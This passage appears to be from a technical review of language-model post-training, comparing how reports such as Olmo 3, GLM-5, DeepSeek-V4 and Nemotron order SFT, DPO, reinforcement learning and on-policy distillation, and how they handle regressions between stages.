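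About 23,000 of the DPO prompts asked for precise instruction following, so a lack of relevant data can't explain the drops, but the quality of the answers might. Ettinger and colleagues checked that the SFT answers obeyed their instructions, but for the chosen answers in DPO they list only filters for topic and model identity.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for meeting every constraint in a prompt then raised IFEval well above its earlier scores. In the larger model, it also reversed some of DPO's gains. By the end of the longer run, AlpacaEval had returned to exactly 69.1, and PopQA was 2.2 points below its score after SFT. A developer who looked only at the final model could not tell that DPO had improved both scores.

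Safety improved at every stage, including by almost 15 points during the extra reinforcement learning. The listed data for that stage cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. This looks like positive transfer, though the combined score doesn't rule out over-refusal.

Ettinger and colleagues also give a reason for keeping DPO. Further SFT on answers from Qwen 3 32B made their model worse, but DPO improved it when they used Qwen 3 32B's answers as the chosen ones and paired them with rejected answers from the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B. Reinforcement learning also produced larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT. In their earlier recipes, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, a model judged answers from many different models to form the pairs. Developers then saw preference training mainly as a way to match human preferences, but in the Olmo 3 reasoning models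 it has become another way to teach reasoning.

### Which developers still use DPO

Other developers have kept DPO but changed the training stages around it. *Thomson* (2026) describes training an existing model further on new documents. Its developers found that simple SFT could quickly degrade general ability, even with a broad mixture that included replay, whereas DPO was much more robust. They dropped the separate SFT stage and ran two stages of DPO before reinforcement learning, with some SFT supervision where a task needed it. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that went through DPO before its first reinforcement-learning run. After the second run stalled and became unstable, the developers added two short SFT stages and averaged checkpoints before trying a third run.

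Several reports on larger projects do not list DPO among the main stages. These include *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on leading Chinese open models, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning. Mellum2's developers had a program check answers to assign rewards, instead of learning rewards from human preferences, because every training prompt had a clearly correct answer and a learned reward would add noise.

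| Report | Main stages, in order | DPO listed | What the developers do about regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues | SFT, DPO, RL | Yes | Mixed data, selection among runs, averaging |
| *Thomson* | Continued pre-training, two DPO stages, RL | Yes | No separate SFT stage |
| *Limite 1B* | Distillation, DPO, two RL runs, SFT, third RL run | Yes | Short SFT stages with averaging |
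| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | SFT, RL on many tasks at once, RL from human feedback | No | Merged stages |
| *GLM-5* | SFT, reasoning RL, agent RL, general RL, distillation | No | Distillation from earlier checkpoints |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | SFT and RL for each specialist, then distillation | No | Distillation in place of mixed RL |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | SFT, RL, distillation from several teachers | No | Distillation from specialists |

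Experiments on SFT followed by DPO study a sequence that some of the largest open projects have replaced. Preference training is still used, however. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a separate "alignment teacher", trained mostly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. This separation keeps preference updates from directly overwriting the main model, but the main model can still pick up the teacher's weaknesses.

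### Merging stages and distilling from old checkpoints

Developers who train in many stages report regressions. *GLM-5* warns that optimizing for one objective after another can cause "cumulative degradation" of earlier abilities. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its performance in mathematics, and that training on human preferences could come partly at the expense of instruction following. Carefully ordering the stages reduced these problems but did not remove them.

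One response is to use fewer stages. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the company's previous models were trained on different tasks in separate stages, while the new ones are trained on all the tasks together. Scores on a range of reasoning and agent tests rose steadily during that training. This approach resembles the joint training that Fernando and colleagues proposed, but it combines tasks within reinforcement learning and keeps SFT as a separate stage.

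The other common response is on-policy distillation. In GLM-5, the teachers that score the model's answers are checkpoints saved at the end of earlier stages, and the prompts come from those stages' training data. The training signal for each token is

A = log(π_teacher / π_student)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the signal is −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. An old checkpoint used as the teacher can thus restore a skill without new example answers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage".

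Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses the checkpoint with the best validation score in each test category as a teacher. DeepSeek-V4's developers train a separate specialist for each domain, with SFT and then reinforcement learning, instead of training every skill in one sequence. They use distillation for the final stage, where the previous version used mixed reinforcement learning.

Replay takes more training steps with each new stage, which may help explain the appeal of a single recovery stage at the end. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) works through a sequence of 15 stages, each with 21 steps on a new domain and 7 replay steps for every earlier one. The last stage alone needs 98 replay steps, and the whole sequence needs 735, against 315 steps of new training. A recovery stage avoids this growth, but the developer has to keep a checkpoint from every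 stage, and the model may lack some skills until the end. The paper suggests running recovery after every five stages as a compromise.

### The comparisons that developers leave out

These reports describe what developers chose, but seldom show whether the choice was necessary. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* notes that neither *GLM-5* nor *DeepSeek-V4* compares training one model in stages and repairing it by distillation with training separate specialists and combining them by distillation. A fair test would give both methods the same starting model, data and compute. The ACLArena results support distillation from earlier checkpoints, but they come from a single 8-billion-parameter model.

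Even Olmo 3's stage-by-stage scores aren't enough to isolate the cause of the drop in IFEval, because DPO changed the loss, the mixture of prompts and the source of the answers all at once. Two extra runs would help, one with SFT on the chosen DPO answers and one with DPO on pairs whose chosen answers all followed their instructions. If IFEval fell in the first run and held steady in the second, the drop probably came from the answers rather than the loss.

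A developer's statement that a method "mitigates" regression is also weaker evidence than scores from before and after the method was applied. The developer has usually tuned that method and has little reason to put as much effort into an alternative. Closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic disclose even less about their training stages, so outsiders can test their finished models for over-refusal or lost skills but can't trace either problem to a particular stage.
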